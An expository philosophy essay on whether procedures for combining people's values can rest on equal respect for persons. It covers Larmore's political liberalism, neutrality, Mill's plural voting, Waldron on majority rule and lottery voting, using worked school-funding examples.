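# Equal respect for persons as a basis for procedures that combine people's values

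## What does it mean to presuppose equal persons but not neutral outcomes?

A value aggregation procedure is a rule that takes the values, preferences or judgments of many people and returns one decision or ranking. Elections are the familiar example, and markets, which register what people will pay for, are another. Groups use such rules when their members disagree about what is good but must still act together. Much of the appeal comes from the belief that the rule itself favours nobody's values.

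Choosing a rule for combining people's values already involves moral judgments. On one view, a procedure may still favour some results over others, provided that it treats the people whose values it combines as equals. This view draws chiefly on the philosopher Charles Larmore's *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999). Larmore defends political liberalism, which holds that a state's basic principles must be acceptable to reasonable people who disagree about religion, morality and the good life. His argument applies most easily to procedures whose results a state enforces, since people who are outvoted on a tax, for example, must still pay it.

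### The choices that come before the vote

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examined proposals to make machines act on the aggregate ethical views of society. According to Baum, the designers of any such scheme must decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them.

Whose views go in? The council could ask resident adults only, or add parents from the next town whose children attend the schools, or add the pupils. Elections routinely leave children out, and Baum points out that about a quarter of the human population is under 15. (He calls this the question of "standing", in the sense of a right to take part. Equal standing, as used below, is a broader idea.)

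Finding out what a person values is not a neutral process either. A mother may tell a pollster that children of all faiths should learn together, and then enrol her own at the parish school. Her answer and her choice suggest opposite values, and there is some reason to treat either as her true view. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount future gains against present ones. The rates ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity, and much of the spread seems to come from the method of measurement.

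Then the council has to combine the answers. Take three voters and three policies:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Secular schools only | Every faith's schools | Majority church's schools |
| Ben | Every faith's schools | Majority church's schools | Secular schools only |
| Cleo | Majority church's schools | Secular schools only | Every faith's schools |

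Secular schools beat every faith's schools, every faith's schools beat the majority church's, and the majority church's beat secular schools, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the council holds two rounds and sends the winner of the first into the second, the order of the rounds decides which option wins. The majority church's schools win if the first round is between secular schools and every faith's, while secular schools win if it is between every faith's and the majority church's. Each voter has exactly one vote in each round, yet the chair can still pick the result by choosing the order. A straight vote between two options avoids this problem, but somebody has still chosen the two options and the voters.

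The council might put these prior questions to a vote as well, but it would then need to decide who votes and how to count their votes. Baum calls this the problem of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote" and gives the example of women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Adding another procedure moves the moral choice back a step without making it smaller. Appealing to a more general impartiality does not obviously help either, because, as Nagel observed in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, political opponents disagree even about what kind of equal respect they owe one another.

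### The reply in outline

The regress is a problem only if every choice of procedure needs another procedure behind it. The reply denies that.

1. Every value aggregation procedure rests on choices about who counts, how to find out what they value and how to combine the answers, and those choices make some results likelier than others.
2. People who must live under the results can fairly ask for a justification of the procedure. They cannot fairly ask for one that favours no result, because there is none to be had.
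3. They can ask that the procedure treat them as equals, so that no person counts for more than another by birth, rank, sex or creed.
4. This premise is thin: it says so little about how to live that people with very different moral outlooks can accept it.
5. The justification can therefore end at the premise, and no further procedure has to select it.

The last step depends on where the premise gets its authority. In Larmore's account, constitutional principles bind citizens because citizens can reasonably agree to them. But respect for persons is the reason for seeking such agreement, so its authority cannot come from that agreement, and a vote could not grant or remove it.

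Neutrality can rest on a commitment that is not itself neutral without contradiction. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten imagines the United States staying out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which has also stayed out. The neutrality is genuine even though the motive is partial. Patten calls such neutrality "downstream" of other values. An objector who shows that the underlying value is a particular one that some people do not share has identified a commitment to challenge, but has not shown that the position is incoherent.

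### Neutral in what respect?

In *Liberal neutrality on the good*, Arneson describes the ideal of the neutral state, which he rejects, as a generalization of religious tolerance. On this ideal, a government should take no side among views of the good life, just as it takes no side among churches. But a government can be neutral in its results, its aims, or its reasons. The city's schools show how it can be neutral in one of these ways without being neutral in another.

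Patten says a state violates neutrality of effect when it adopts a policy that makes one conception of the good more successful than it would be under some baseline, without doing as much for its rivals. Success can mean having more adherents or being easier to live by. A city that funds only the majority church's schools violates this standard. A city that funds every faith's schools on the same terms may also violate it, because a faith with nine families cannot fill a classroom. In Patten's example, the authority opens a public field to all team sports in a town full of softball players, but the few cricketers still don't have enough people for a game. By this standard almost no policy is neutral, and even the basic liberties fail, since unpopular ways of life do worse when people are free to leave them. Most defenders of state neutrality mention this version only to set it aside, according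 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, which also cites an argument by Wall (2001) that they do so too quickly.

Neutrality of aim forbids the state to adopt a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. Neutrality of justification forbids it to base a policy ultimately on a judgment about the value of such a conception. A policy that meets one requirement usually meets the other, but not always. Suppose a council funds the majority church's schools to help the church grow, because it believes that churchgoers commit fewer crimes. The policy violates neutrality of aim but not neutrality of justification, since its fundamental reason is public safety rather than the worth of the church's teaching. If the council funds the schools because it believes the teaching is true, it violates neutrality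 of justification. If it funds them because they have spare classrooms, it satisfies both requirements, even though the church may gain just as many members.

Larmore defends neutrality of justification. He holds that the principles of political association must not depend on religious convictions or any other comprehensive view of how to live, including the individualism of Locke, Kant and Mill. He does not promise that all ways of life will prosper equally. He also limits the demand chiefly to basic, constitutional principles, which will leave many decisions to less exacting rules such as majority voting, where appeals to disputed ideals of the good may sometimes be appropriate. On that view, a citizen of the imagined city could vote for church schools on religious grounds, but the rules on who may vote and what a majority may do to a minority would need a justification that does not depend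 on religion or any other comprehensive view.

Patten objects that a test of the state's reasons permits too much. A state could pass it while establishing an official church, if it did so purely to strengthen its own authority in the eyes of the majority. He proposes asking whether the state's policies accommodate rival conceptions equally, whatever their effects. This test handles the official church better, but it doesn't determine which school policy a city should adopt. The city could pay for no religious schools, run common schools that teach what families of every outlook can use, or support each faith's schools on equal terms. All three are arguably equal accommodation, and they would produce very different cities.

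### Respect and esteem

We can treat people as equals even though some are wiser, kinder or more competent than others, and most moralities allow us to respect them more for it. Stephen Darwall's "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977) explains how by distinguishing appraisal respect from recognition respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for a person's character or achievements, and it properly varies with merit. Recognition respect is a disposition to give something its proper weight when deciding what to do. Recognition respect for persons means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, which is true of everyone regardless of merit. For example, a judge may think very poorly of a defendant and still owe him a full hearing.

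Equal standing is a claim about recognition respect, so it does not require anyone to think all opinions equally sound or all lives equally admirable. But Darwall's distinction does not establish equality by itself, because people can also recognise rank. They stand when a judge comes in, for example, whatever they think of her. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, therefore prefers to divide respect into hierarchical and egalitarian forms. He takes the hierarchical form to be the fundamental one and thinks the Enlightenment, and Kant in particular, brought about a shift to the egalitarian form. If he is right, someone who ties respect to rank is using the word in its older sense rather than misunderstanding it.

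### Four levels of equal standing

"All persons are equal" can express at least four claims:

1. Equal worth: no person's life or fate matters more than another's.
2. An equal claim to a justification: those who impose rules on others owe each of them reasons.
3. Equal legal and social status: law and custom assign no one a lower place.
4. An equal say: each person's input has the same weight in the procedure.

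People often accept one of these and deny the next. A believer may accept that people have equal worth but deny that they have an equal claim to a justification, holding that every soul is equally precious to God and that a king answers only to God.

A legislator may agree that he owes women reasons for the laws they live under, and then offer reasons why a wife should be legally subject to her husband. He grants the second level and denies the third. If owing women reasons only means explaining himself, he has done so, but his position is much harder to defend if the reasons must be ones that the women themselves could accept.

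Equal status without an equal say is the most common combination. Every US state has two senators regardless of population, so residents of small states have more Senate representation per person than residents of large ones, although both live under the same federal law. Baum notes that the framers arranged this to protect the small states. Someone can defend the arrangement today without thinking that Californians are worth less than anyone else. The formal condition of anonymity, under which swapping which person holds which view never changes the result, belongs to this fourth level.

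A higher level does not always guarantee the ones below it. For example, someone might accept one person, one vote as a truce among groups that cannot subdue each other, while privately regarding half the electorate as his inferiors.

Larmore's premise belongs to the second level. Equal respect, in his sense, requires that coercive principles be as justifiable to each person who must obey them as they are to those who impose them. He describes this as an individual right, more fundamental than the familiar constitutional rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* gives a related starting point for the wider family of views that includes his. It holds that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral or political authority, and that everyone is equal in this respect. Neither formulation mentions votes, so it takes further argument to get from an equal claim to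 be given reasons to an equal say in a procedure.

### Two senses of "thin"

Step 4 of the reply moves from the claim that the premise has little content to the claim that it is widely acceptable. "Thin" can mean either, but a premise can have one property without the other. The rule "the eldest decides" has very little content, since it leaves open what to worship, whom to marry and how to bring up children, yet many people would refuse to live by it. In a village where everyone belongs to one church, the whole catechism may be generally accepted even though it has a lot of content.

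As Larmore argues, respect for persons entails no comprehensive moral philosophy and has a place in many otherwise dissimilar ideas of the good, including some that value tradition and belonging above critical reflection. He acknowledges, however, that not everyone accepts the principle. Many of the conceptions of the good that reject it preach obedience to traditional authority, but he also mentions individualists who exalt a creative few and despise the rest. He does not think that people who reject it must be reasoning badly. He uses "reasonable" to mean thinking and conversing in good faith with the ordinary capacities of reason, which a person can do without arriving at respect for persons. For John Rawls, the other leading political liberal, "reasonable" already includes a willingness to seek and keep fair terms of cooperation, so much of the moral commitment is part of the word's meaning.

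The premise can be true even if not everyone accepts it. Larmore (2005), in *Respect for Persons*, distinguishes universal validity from universal accessibility. He takes the equal dignity of all human beings to hold for everyone, although the idea grew out of particular religious and cultural traditions and people elsewhere may have lacked the history needed to appreciate it. This gives the reply the stopping point it needs, since the regress ends because the premise is true, whether or not everyone accepts it. But a believer in natural rank could claim the same for his own premise.

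Hierarchical traditions, such as caste orders and some religious moralities, give people unequal standing by birth, sex or creed at one or more of the four levels. If their adherents sincerely reject equal standing, does a procedure that presupposes it take sides against them?

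## How does Larmore get from respect for persons to neutral justification?

Whether the premise of equal standing is neutral toward hierarchical traditions depends partly on what it requires. Larmore argues that it requires a state's basic principles to be justified without depending on any disputed view of how to live. His argument starts from the fact that states use force.

Suppose a city's charter requires every household to help pay for the majority church's schools, on the ground that the church's teaching is true. The city fines anyone who refuses, and a father of another faith pays to avoid the fine. If Larmore is right, the city fails to respect him, even if the teaching is true and the schools are excellent.

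### From coercion to justification

The argument runs as follows:

1. Political principles are coercive: a state stands ready to use force against people who break them.
2. Force is not wrong in itself, since political association would be impossible without it.
3. Persons can think and act on the basis of reasons.
4. To secure people's obedience by threats alone is to treat them merely as means, and not also as ends.
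5. Respecting people as ends therefore requires that coercive principles be as justifiable to them as to those who impose the principles.
6. People who reason in good faith disagree about religion and the good life, so a principle that depends on one disputed view of these things is not justifiable to all of them.
7. The basic principles of political life must therefore not depend on any such view.

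Calling political principles coercive assumes that we can separate the moral rules we may force people to obey from those by which we may only judge them. For example, someone who betrays a friend's secret deserves reproach, but few people think the police should get involved. Larmore holds that we draw this boundary ourselves when we decide which conduct to control by force. He could have started from a broader theory, such as T. M. Scanlon's view that moral rules in general are those nobody could reasonably reject. He thinks that theory is too controversial, because it makes good sense to say that a man who has lived so badly that he no longer cares about morality still has moral duties. People who believe this can accept an argument limited to coercion, because it lets them condemn others by standards those others reject, as long as they don't enforce those standards.

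The limit is a problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, not everything a state does is coercive. A state may force nobody to do anything when it decides which marriages to recognise or how to spend lottery proceeds, yet it seems that it should be able to justify these decisions to everyone. Larmore (2020), in *What Is Political Philosophy?*, answers a related objection about official speeches in favour of one religion. He says such speeches are objectionable because the pressure comes from a body with coercive powers, whereas a private organisation could make the same speeches without any problem. This explains what is wrong with the speeches, but it is less clear what it implies for the lottery proceeds. The argument also hardly applies to a value aggregation procedure whose results nobody enforces, such as an advisory poll.

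Larmore sets anarchists aside rather quickly with the premise that force is not wrong in itself. They would agree that politics is impossible without force and conclude that we should do without politics. For everyone else, the premise changes the question from whether a state may use force to when it may.

Larmore's description of persons is modest, since a monk who has vowed obedience acts on reasons as much as a freethinker does. But threats also work through reasons. The father pays because he sees good reason to fear the fine. Larmore replies that the city is only exploiting the father's ability to act on reasons to get what it wants. It relies on its own reason to decide whether the rule is acceptable, and on the father's only to make him comply.

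The step from "threats alone" to justifiability is harder to defend. Suppose the city sends a priest to explain to the father, patiently and honestly, why the church's teaching is true. The city is no longer relying on threats alone, but it is still making him pay on grounds he cannot accept. To condemn this too, Larmore must assume that giving someone a reason engages his capacity to reason only if he could come to accept that reason from his own perspective.

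The move from justifiability to neutrality also needs care, because Larmore says in his later work that citizens need not all have the same reason for accepting a principle. A Baptist might accept freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist because officials know nothing about God. Each relies on a view that the other rejects, but the principle doesn't depend on either view alone. The clause about church schools does depend on a single view, because the city's only ground for it is the truth of the church's teaching.

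### Respect comes before agreement

Larmore treats respect for persons as the reason for seeking agreement at all. He does not defend it by pointing out that most citizens already believe in it, as one might expect a political liberal to do. Similarly, two neighbours who quarrel about a hedge may look for terms that both can accept, but their willingness to look is not one of those terms.

Respect also determines which agreements count. Larmore judges political principles by what citizens would accept if they reasoned in good faith and had a moral commitment to equal respect. A citizen therefore cannot defeat a principle just by objecting that it denies his group the superiority he thinks it deserves.

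Larmore uses this point against Rawls, who called his own conception "doctrinally autonomous", meaning that citizens, in their political role, should not regard their principles as moral requirements imposed from outside. Larmore agrees that no enlightened monarch may impose principles on citizens. But if Rawls also meant that no moral requirement binds them independently of their collective will, Larmore thinks he was wrong, and that Rawls's own theory shows why. Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice in an "original position", in which they do not know their own talents or their own view of the good life. He suggests that they would also choose the liberal principle of legitimacy there. But Rawls made these people ignorant because he was already committed to fairness, so that commitment cannot get its authority from their choice.

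Larmore later adds that the liberal principle of legitimacy passes its own test, since citizens as Rawls describes them can see reason to accept it. Passing the test does not justify the principle, because people have also based legitimacy on the will of God or the ways of their forefathers, and a principle that all laws must follow God's will might pass its own test just as easily.

Young (2002), in *Illusions of Difference?*, argues that the differences between Rawls and Larmore are cosmetic. He says that Larmore's theory, like Rawls's, works only for an audience of reasonable people, who are more likely than others to accept equal respect. Young may be right about who will support a liberal state. But the two theories disagree about what is wrong with someone who thinks clearly and still believes that some people naturally rank above others. Rawls's definition makes this person unreasonable,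 while Larmore's allows that he may be reasoning perfectly well, so a liberal who follows Larmore has to say that he is mistaken about morality.

Jürgen Habermas wants democracy to be more independent of prior moral principles than Rawls does. In *Between Facts and Norms* he argues that citizens can regard coercive law as legitimate only if they can see themselves as its authors. The only thing he places before their self-government is his principle D, which holds that a norm is valid if and only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. He describes D as normative but not moral.

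Habermas sometimes defends D by arguing that religious and metaphysical doctrines have lost their rational credibility, so that only agreement is left to give norms authority. Larmore denies that they have lost it, and he thinks the conclusion would not follow even if they had. Someone who had given up religion might decide to maximise the general welfare instead, or might despair of political life without shared ultimate truths. At other times Habermas argues that D is already implicit in the practice of discussing norms with other people. Larmore doubts that this practice implies D, because many people, including Larmore himself, discuss morality in earnest while believing that its basic rules bind even those who would never agree to them. D is therefore a disputed moral claim if it applies to all norms. It is more plausible if it applies only to coercive norms, but it then amounts to Rawls's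 principle of legitimacy and gets its authority from respect for persons.

Habermas replied to an earlier version of this criticism that citizens grant one another rights as they form a collective will, and that rights against the state develop from these. But he described the citizens as "recognizing one another as equals" when they do so. Larmore argues that they cannot acquire this recognition by founding the association, because it determines what kind of association they found. After all, modern dictatorships also claim to express the will of the people.

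The same holds for a procedure for combining people's values whose designers say that its users authorised it. Somebody must already have decided whose authorisation to seek and that each person's authorisation mattered. But showing that democrats rely on respect doesn't show that they are right to do so, and an opponent of democracy could agree with everything Larmore says against Rawls and Habermas.

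### How the argument developed

Larmore has not always based his argument on respect alone. He first set out his political liberalism in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), much of which he has since revised. Young recounts that the book already distinguished disagreement about ideals from pluralism, the doctrine that there are many independent and equally valuable ideals. Larmore believes that pluralism is true, but he refuses to base liberalism on it because reasonable people dispute pluralism too.

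Larmore's 1990 essay "Political Liberalism" presented liberal thought as a response to two problems: finding moral limits to government power, and deciding what common good a government may pursue when reasonable people disagree about the good life. In *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, Larmore (1994) cites that essay for the idea that because principles of political association are coercive, they should be justifiable to everyone they bind.

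*The Morals of Modernity* (1996) based the argument on two norms. The first, a norm of rational dialogue, required people who disagreed to fall back on beliefs they still shared and use these to settle the dispute or get round it. As Young explains, this norm could not stop the stronger side from ending the conversation and using force. The second, a norm of equal respect, had to supply the reason to keep talking. The 1999 paper has no separate norm of dialogue and makes respect the foundation.

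The fullest version is an essay from 2015 that Larmore revised and expanded for his 2020 book, where he says it supersedes the earlier versions. The most important change is in his account of persons. In 1999 he described them as beings who can think and act on reasons. He now notes that the higher animals can do that too, and adds that persons can also reflect on whether their apparent reasons are good ones. This gives him a better account of what is wrong with threats. The fine makes use of the father's ability to respond to reasons, but it bypasses his ability to judge whether the rule is a good one. Larmore insists that this view is not disguised individualism, because religious people also reflect on their reasons, even if they do so within their faith.

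He also relies less on agreement. A principle is legitimate if each person can see a reason for it from his own perspective, whether or not he has accepted it. A person can "see" a reason, in this sense, only if it really exists and he could reach it from what he already believes. In the book, Larmore also states openly that the test assumes a commitment to respect, even in people who lack one.

In the 1999 paper Larmore called respect a higher moral authority without asking what it rests on. In the book he says that he knows of no deeper principle and that there may not be one, since justification has to stop somewhere. This reflects his general view that we need to justify changing our beliefs but not keeping them. He had applied this view to history in his 2005 essay, arguing that if we hold a moral belief only because of how the past happened to go, that is no reason to doubt it. On this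 view, people who already accept respect for persons may rely on it without further proof, but believers in natural rank may do the same with their own premise.

### Is an honest explanation enough?

Two critics think respect requires less than justifiability. The political theorist William Galston, in *Liberal Purposes* (1991), holds that we show someone respect by giving him a full account of why we judge him as we do, even if he gives our reasons no weight. By that standard, the priest's visit shows the father respect.

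Larmore accepts that this is one kind of respect, but he says that the word has many meanings and that he wants the one that belongs at the foundations of liberal thought. To find it, he looks at characteristic liberal principles, such as the principle of legitimacy, and asks what idea of respect they rest on. This is a good answer to a critic who already accepts those principles, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts them, because Larmore has used the principle of legitimacy to decide which kind of respect matters. His argument is better understood as an account of what liberals are committed to than as a proof that everyone who values respect must be a liberal. He presents it in much the same way, by asking why we believe, if we do, that the basic terms of political life should be open to reasonable agreement.

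Christopher Eberle asks for more than an explanation. In *Religious Conviction in Liberal Politics* (2002), he argues that citizens who favour a coercive rule must do their best to show other people that those people have reason, from their own perspective, to accept it. If this fails and the citizens still believe they have good reason to support the rule, they may impose it anyway. Larmore calls this "a recipe for a very illiberal politics", but that objection is unlikely to trouble anyone who is not already a liberal. His better reply is that the coercion itself, as well as the conversation before it, must be compatible with respect. After the priest leaves, the father still faces the fine, and fear of it is still his only reason to pay.

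Eberle's position still has some merit. A citizen who would much rather persuade than compel is not treating other people merely as tools. A state that never explained itself could pass Larmore's test if people could see reason to accept its principles, yet most of us would think it disrespectful. So the effort to persuade matters, but it seems to matter in addition to the terms on which a state uses force. The father could be grateful for the priest's courtesy and still object to the fine. Larmore has the stronger argument, but it needs the claim that respect governs the grounds of coercion as well as the fact that persons act on reasons.

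### Whose mistakes may a state correct?

In "Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism" (2011), Martha Nussbaum objects to the role that good reasoning plays in political liberalism. She notes that "reasonable" can be a purely ethical term or can also include standards of good thinking. She prefers the purely ethical sense, which lets a believer in astrology count as reasonable if she is willing to treat her fellow citizens as equals. Nussbaum argues that political liberals who add intellectual standards have trouble distinguishing their view from perfectionism, the view that a state may promote sound ideals of the good life over unsound ones. She rejects perfectionism because it fails to respect people whose deepest commitments the state disfavours.

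Larmore's own sense of "reasonable" is purely about how people think, which is the opposite of Nussbaum's view. She complains that he slights religious citizens. Larmore replies that she has misunderstood him, because he does not oppose reason to faith. In his view, people who start from revelation still reason when they interpret it, deal with doubts and fit it together with their other beliefs. He also does not think people must reason well to be owed respect. A state owes careless thinkers principles that they could see reason to accept if they reasoned properly from their own starting points.

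Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, answers Nussbaum from the perfectionist side. He argues that an adequate account of respect for persons must refer to how well they reason, so political liberals were right to include intellectual standards. But he adds that perfectionists can then offer an appealing account of respect too. As Larmore reads him, Wall builds on the case of the careless thinker by arguing that if a state may hold people to principles they overlook because they reason badly, it may also hold them to principles they reject because their view of the good is unsound.

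Larmore replies that this doesn't follow, and that Wall leaves it unclear who decides which views of the good are sound. But Larmore faces a similar question, because somebody must also judge what a citizen could see reason to accept. The difference between the two kinds of correction is a stronger defence. Suppose the father wants the law to punish heretics because he has misread his scripture, which forbids forced worship. A state that holds him to religious freedom can appeal to something he already believes. If the scripture does call for punishment, and the state says only that the scripture is false, the state has to replace his starting point with its own. In Larmore's terms, he may then have a reason to accept religious freedom, but he cannot see it. Since respect is supposed to engage his ability to judge reasons, it makes sense to limit it to reasons he can see.

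Larmore makes one exception to this limit. His test assumes that everyone is committed to respect for persons, and for some people that does replace a starting point. A perfectionist can fairly ask why this is the only moral truth a state may assume on a citizen's behalf. Larmore answers that respect is the reason for looking for principles others can accept. That explains why respect has a special place in his theory, but a perfectionist who doesn't share the theory has no reason to give it that place.

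### Reasons and votes

Even if every step of the argument holds, it concerns how coercive principles are justified, not how much weight each person's view gets in a count. The philosopher David Enoch objects that the quality of the reasons for a principle should matter, not whose reasons they are. Larmore answers that his idea of equality allows us to give our reasons for imposing a principle more weight than other people's reasons for rejecting it. It requires only that each of those people be able to see some reason for the principle.

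A principle has to pass this test for each person separately, whereas a vote adds up people's choices. Suppose the city holds a referendum on the church schools clause in which each adult has one vote, and nine in ten vote in favour. The father's vote counts as much as anyone else's, but the clause is no more justifiable to him than it was before the vote.

Unequal weights can also pass the test. Many committees give the chair a second vote to break ties. This violates anonymity, because the result of a tied vote can change if the chair and another member swap opinions. But every member can see a reason for the rule, since it prevents deadlock.

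Larmore describes the principle of legitimacy as a constraint on constitutions, not an axiom from which to deduce them, and he does not claim to derive a voting system from respect. He expects liberal societies to differ somewhat in how they work out basic rights. A voting rule whose results a state enforces would still have to satisfy the constraint. If the charter gave the father half a vote because of his religion, he could demand a reason that he could accept, and it is hard to think of one. But this case against half a vote depends on there being no good enough reason for it, and the chair's second vote shows that there are sometimes good enough reasons for unequal votes.

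## How much of a procedure does equal standing settle?

Even if the city grants every resident an equal say, which is the fourth level of equal standing, it still has to choose how to count.

The formal counterpart of an equal say is anonymity. A profile (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ) lists each person's ranking of the options, and a rule f takes a profile and returns a result. The rule is anonymous if reordering the persons never changes the result, so an official could cut the names off the ballots and shuffle them without affecting the outcome. The condition goes back to Kenneth May's 1952 characterisation of majority rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats as an early model for work of this kind.

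### Nine voters and three winners

Suppose nine voters choose among three policies. The city would fund only the majority church's schools under A, every faith's schools under B, and only secular schools under C.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A (majority church's) | B (every faith's) | C (secular) |
| 3 | C (secular) | B (every faith's) | A (majority church's) |
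| 2 | B (every faith's) | C (secular) | A (majority church's) |

Under plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins, so A wins with four. A runoff drops B, which has the fewest first places, and puts A against C. The two voters who liked B best prefer C to A, so C wins by five votes to four. The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third:

- A: 4 × 2 = 8
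- B: (4 × 1) + (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 11
- C: (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8

B wins. It also beats each rival head to head, by five to four against A and by six to three against C.

All these rules are anonymous, so equal standing doesn't determine which one to use. A church supporter who loses under the Borda count can object that first choices should matter more, but not that his ballot counted for less than his neighbour's. The rules also treat the options alike: if everyone swapped the names "A" and "C" on their ballots, the names would swap in the result too. Requiring equal treatment of options as well as persons would therefore still leave the city with three possible winners.

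Anonymity is also too weak to guarantee respect. A city that funded the church's schools regardless of the votes would satisfy anonymity, because swapping ballots would never change the result, but it would treat people's views equally only by ignoring all of them. An election in which only men vote can also be anonymous, since the condition applies only to people on the list of voters. Equal standing rules out that election, because under it the city may not leave women off the list because of their sex.

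### Mill's extra votes

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), thought that respect does not require counting everyone equally. He wanted almost every adult to have a vote, but better educated people to have more than one.

Mill argued that when two people with a shared interest in some business disagree about it, one has to give way, and it should be the one with the worse judgment. He admitted that we cannot tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought we could roughly tell which of two large groups is. He suggested that a person's occupation could serve as a test until there was a reliable system of examinations. He supposed that a foreman is generally more intelligent than a labourer, and a banker more than a tradesman. Someone who had done such work successfully for perhaps three years might get two or more votes, as might university graduates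 and members of the professions.

Mill held that wealth itself should not earn anyone extra votes, except as a temporary measure. He also required that the poorest person be able to claim extra votes by passing a voluntary examination, and that the educated never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else, since they might then pass laws to benefit their own class.

His scheme violates anonymity. In a straight vote between A and C, the secular schools win by five to four. If two of the church's four supporters are graduates with a second vote each, the church's schools win by six to five. But if those two graduates swapped preferences with two supporters of secular schools, the secular schools would win by seven to four.

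Mill nevertheless accepted much of what equal standing requires. He held that excluding someone from a common decision insults him by making him "a nobody", whereas giving him a smaller share does not. He also required that people with fewer votes be able to understand the reasons for the difference and see that they are just. This is close to Larmore's demand that each person be able to see a reason for a coercive principle. Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice*, explains how Mill could defend extra votes for some and still call it a personal injustice to deny anyone a vote. On Turner's reading, Mill thinks a vote both communicates a person's interests, so that policy can accommodate them, and advances a view of the common good. The first function supports a vote for everyone, while the second gives Mill his reason for weighting votes by competence.

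Defenders of equal votes have several answers to Mill. In a 1999 book chapter, *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that both rights and democracy rest on confidence in ordinary people's capacity to think responsibly about their own interests and those of others. This supports giving everyone a vote, which Mill already accepted. To rule out a second vote for the banker, Waldron would also have to show that differences in this capacity do not matter once a person has enough of it.

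In a later essay, *Five to Four*, Waldron (2014) observes that most of us reject Mill's scheme out of hand, and suggests that citizens are equals because each has a stake in what happens. Treating a citizen as less than an equal means acting as though their stake did not matter. This argument is persuasive if votes protect people's interests, but less so against Mill's claim that votes also express judgments about what would be best for everyone, since having a stake in a question does not make a person better at answering it.

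David Estlund's reply is more damaging, because it uses Mill's own condition. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, points out that people may reasonably dispute the moral expertise of any proposed elite, where a reasonable objection is one with enough moral weight to defeat a claim to authority. A labourer can agree that some people are wiser than he is and still doubt that bankers are wiser about wages, in which case he cannot see the justice of giving them extra votes. The risk of class legislation, which Mill himself feared, is a good reason for his doubt. But the reply depends on every test of expertise being open to reasonable dispute, so it does not show that unequal votes are disrespectful in themselves.

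### Does respect require majority decision?

Waldron goes further and argues that respect favours majority voting. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that people should settle disagreements about justice and rights this way. He rejects the usual proviso that the majority must not violate individual rights, because rights are among the things people disagree about. Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002) quotes him as saying that giving individual votes equal weight "is a way of respecting persons".

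Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, imagines a citizen who still disagrees with a decision after hearing the reasons for it. She asks why the people who made it got to decide, and why the views of those who agreed with her did not count for more. Waldron answers that millions of people could ask the same thing, and that the procedure gives each of them "the greatest say possible compatible with an equal say for each of the others".

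*Five to Four* describes what equal standing involves when there are two options. A majority vote is neutral between the options and settles the question unless there is a tie. It gives each vote as much weight as possible in the direction the voter cast it, and no vote more weight than another. Waldron relies on May's theorem for the claim that only majority decision meets all these conditions.

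Equal respect for persons does not obviously require neutrality between options. Nebraska's constitution requires five of the state supreme court's seven judges to agree before the court can strike down a law. If four judges think a law unconstitutional and three disagree, the three prevail. The rule favours upholding laws, but it is anonymous, because any three judges who voted to uphold the law would have prevailed. Waldron calls the presumption behind the rule "by no means a silly position". A city could similarly require a two-thirds vote to fund a church and still count each resident's vote equally.

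Waldron's reason for neutrality is that a procedure biased against an option is unfair to the people who support it. This extra premise is plausible, but it requires the vote itself to be neutral among outcomes, and the reply based on equal standing was supposed to work without that neutrality. Larmore also has grounds to reject the premise on constitutional questions, since respect is a reason to make a clause that depends on one church's teaching harder to pass, or to keep it off the ballot.

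Even a vote between two options may have to depart from anonymity or neutrality if there is a tie. Suppose eight voters split evenly and the rule must still name a winner. Miller (1997) notes in *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate* that we can weaken anonymity, as the chair's second vote does, or weaken neutrality by letting one option win ties. Otherwise, we can leave the result to chance.

The theorem does not cover choices among three or more options. One natural extension is to hold a vote between every pair of options, which would choose B for the nine voters. But this method does not always produce a winner, as the case of Ann, Ben and Cleo showed.

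Waldron does not think majority decision suits every question either. He says the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin persuaded him that people in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on whom to throw overboard, though they might fairly vote on whether to draw straws or make the oldest person leave. In the chapter on constitutional democracy, he also accepts that majorities have authority only where people have certain rights, including free speech and freedom of association. His dispute with Dworkin is largely about whether judges should have the final say on those rights. A respectful vote therefore depends on substantial conditions that counting votes does not supply.

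### Drawing one ballot

A lottery can also treat people as equals. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar (1984) proposed as a thought experiment that voters mark their ballots as usual and an official draws one at random to decide the district's winner. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) uses lottery voting to show that democracy and political equality do not by themselves entail majority rule. Everyone votes, and each ballot has the same chance of deciding the result. With the nine voters, A would have a four in nine chance of winning, C three in nine and B two in nine. These chances would stay the same if the voters swapped opinions with one another.

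Waldron replies that a majority vote gives each person more weight than a lottery does. Estlund sets out a way to check this. Suppose nine people vote between two options. One person's vote decides the result if the other eight split evenly. If each of those eight is equally likely to vote either way, 70 of their 256 possible voting patterns are even splits, so her chance of deciding the result is about 27 percent. In a lottery, the chance that her ballot is drawn is one in nine, or about 11 percent. With 101 voters, the figures are about 8 percent and 1 percent.

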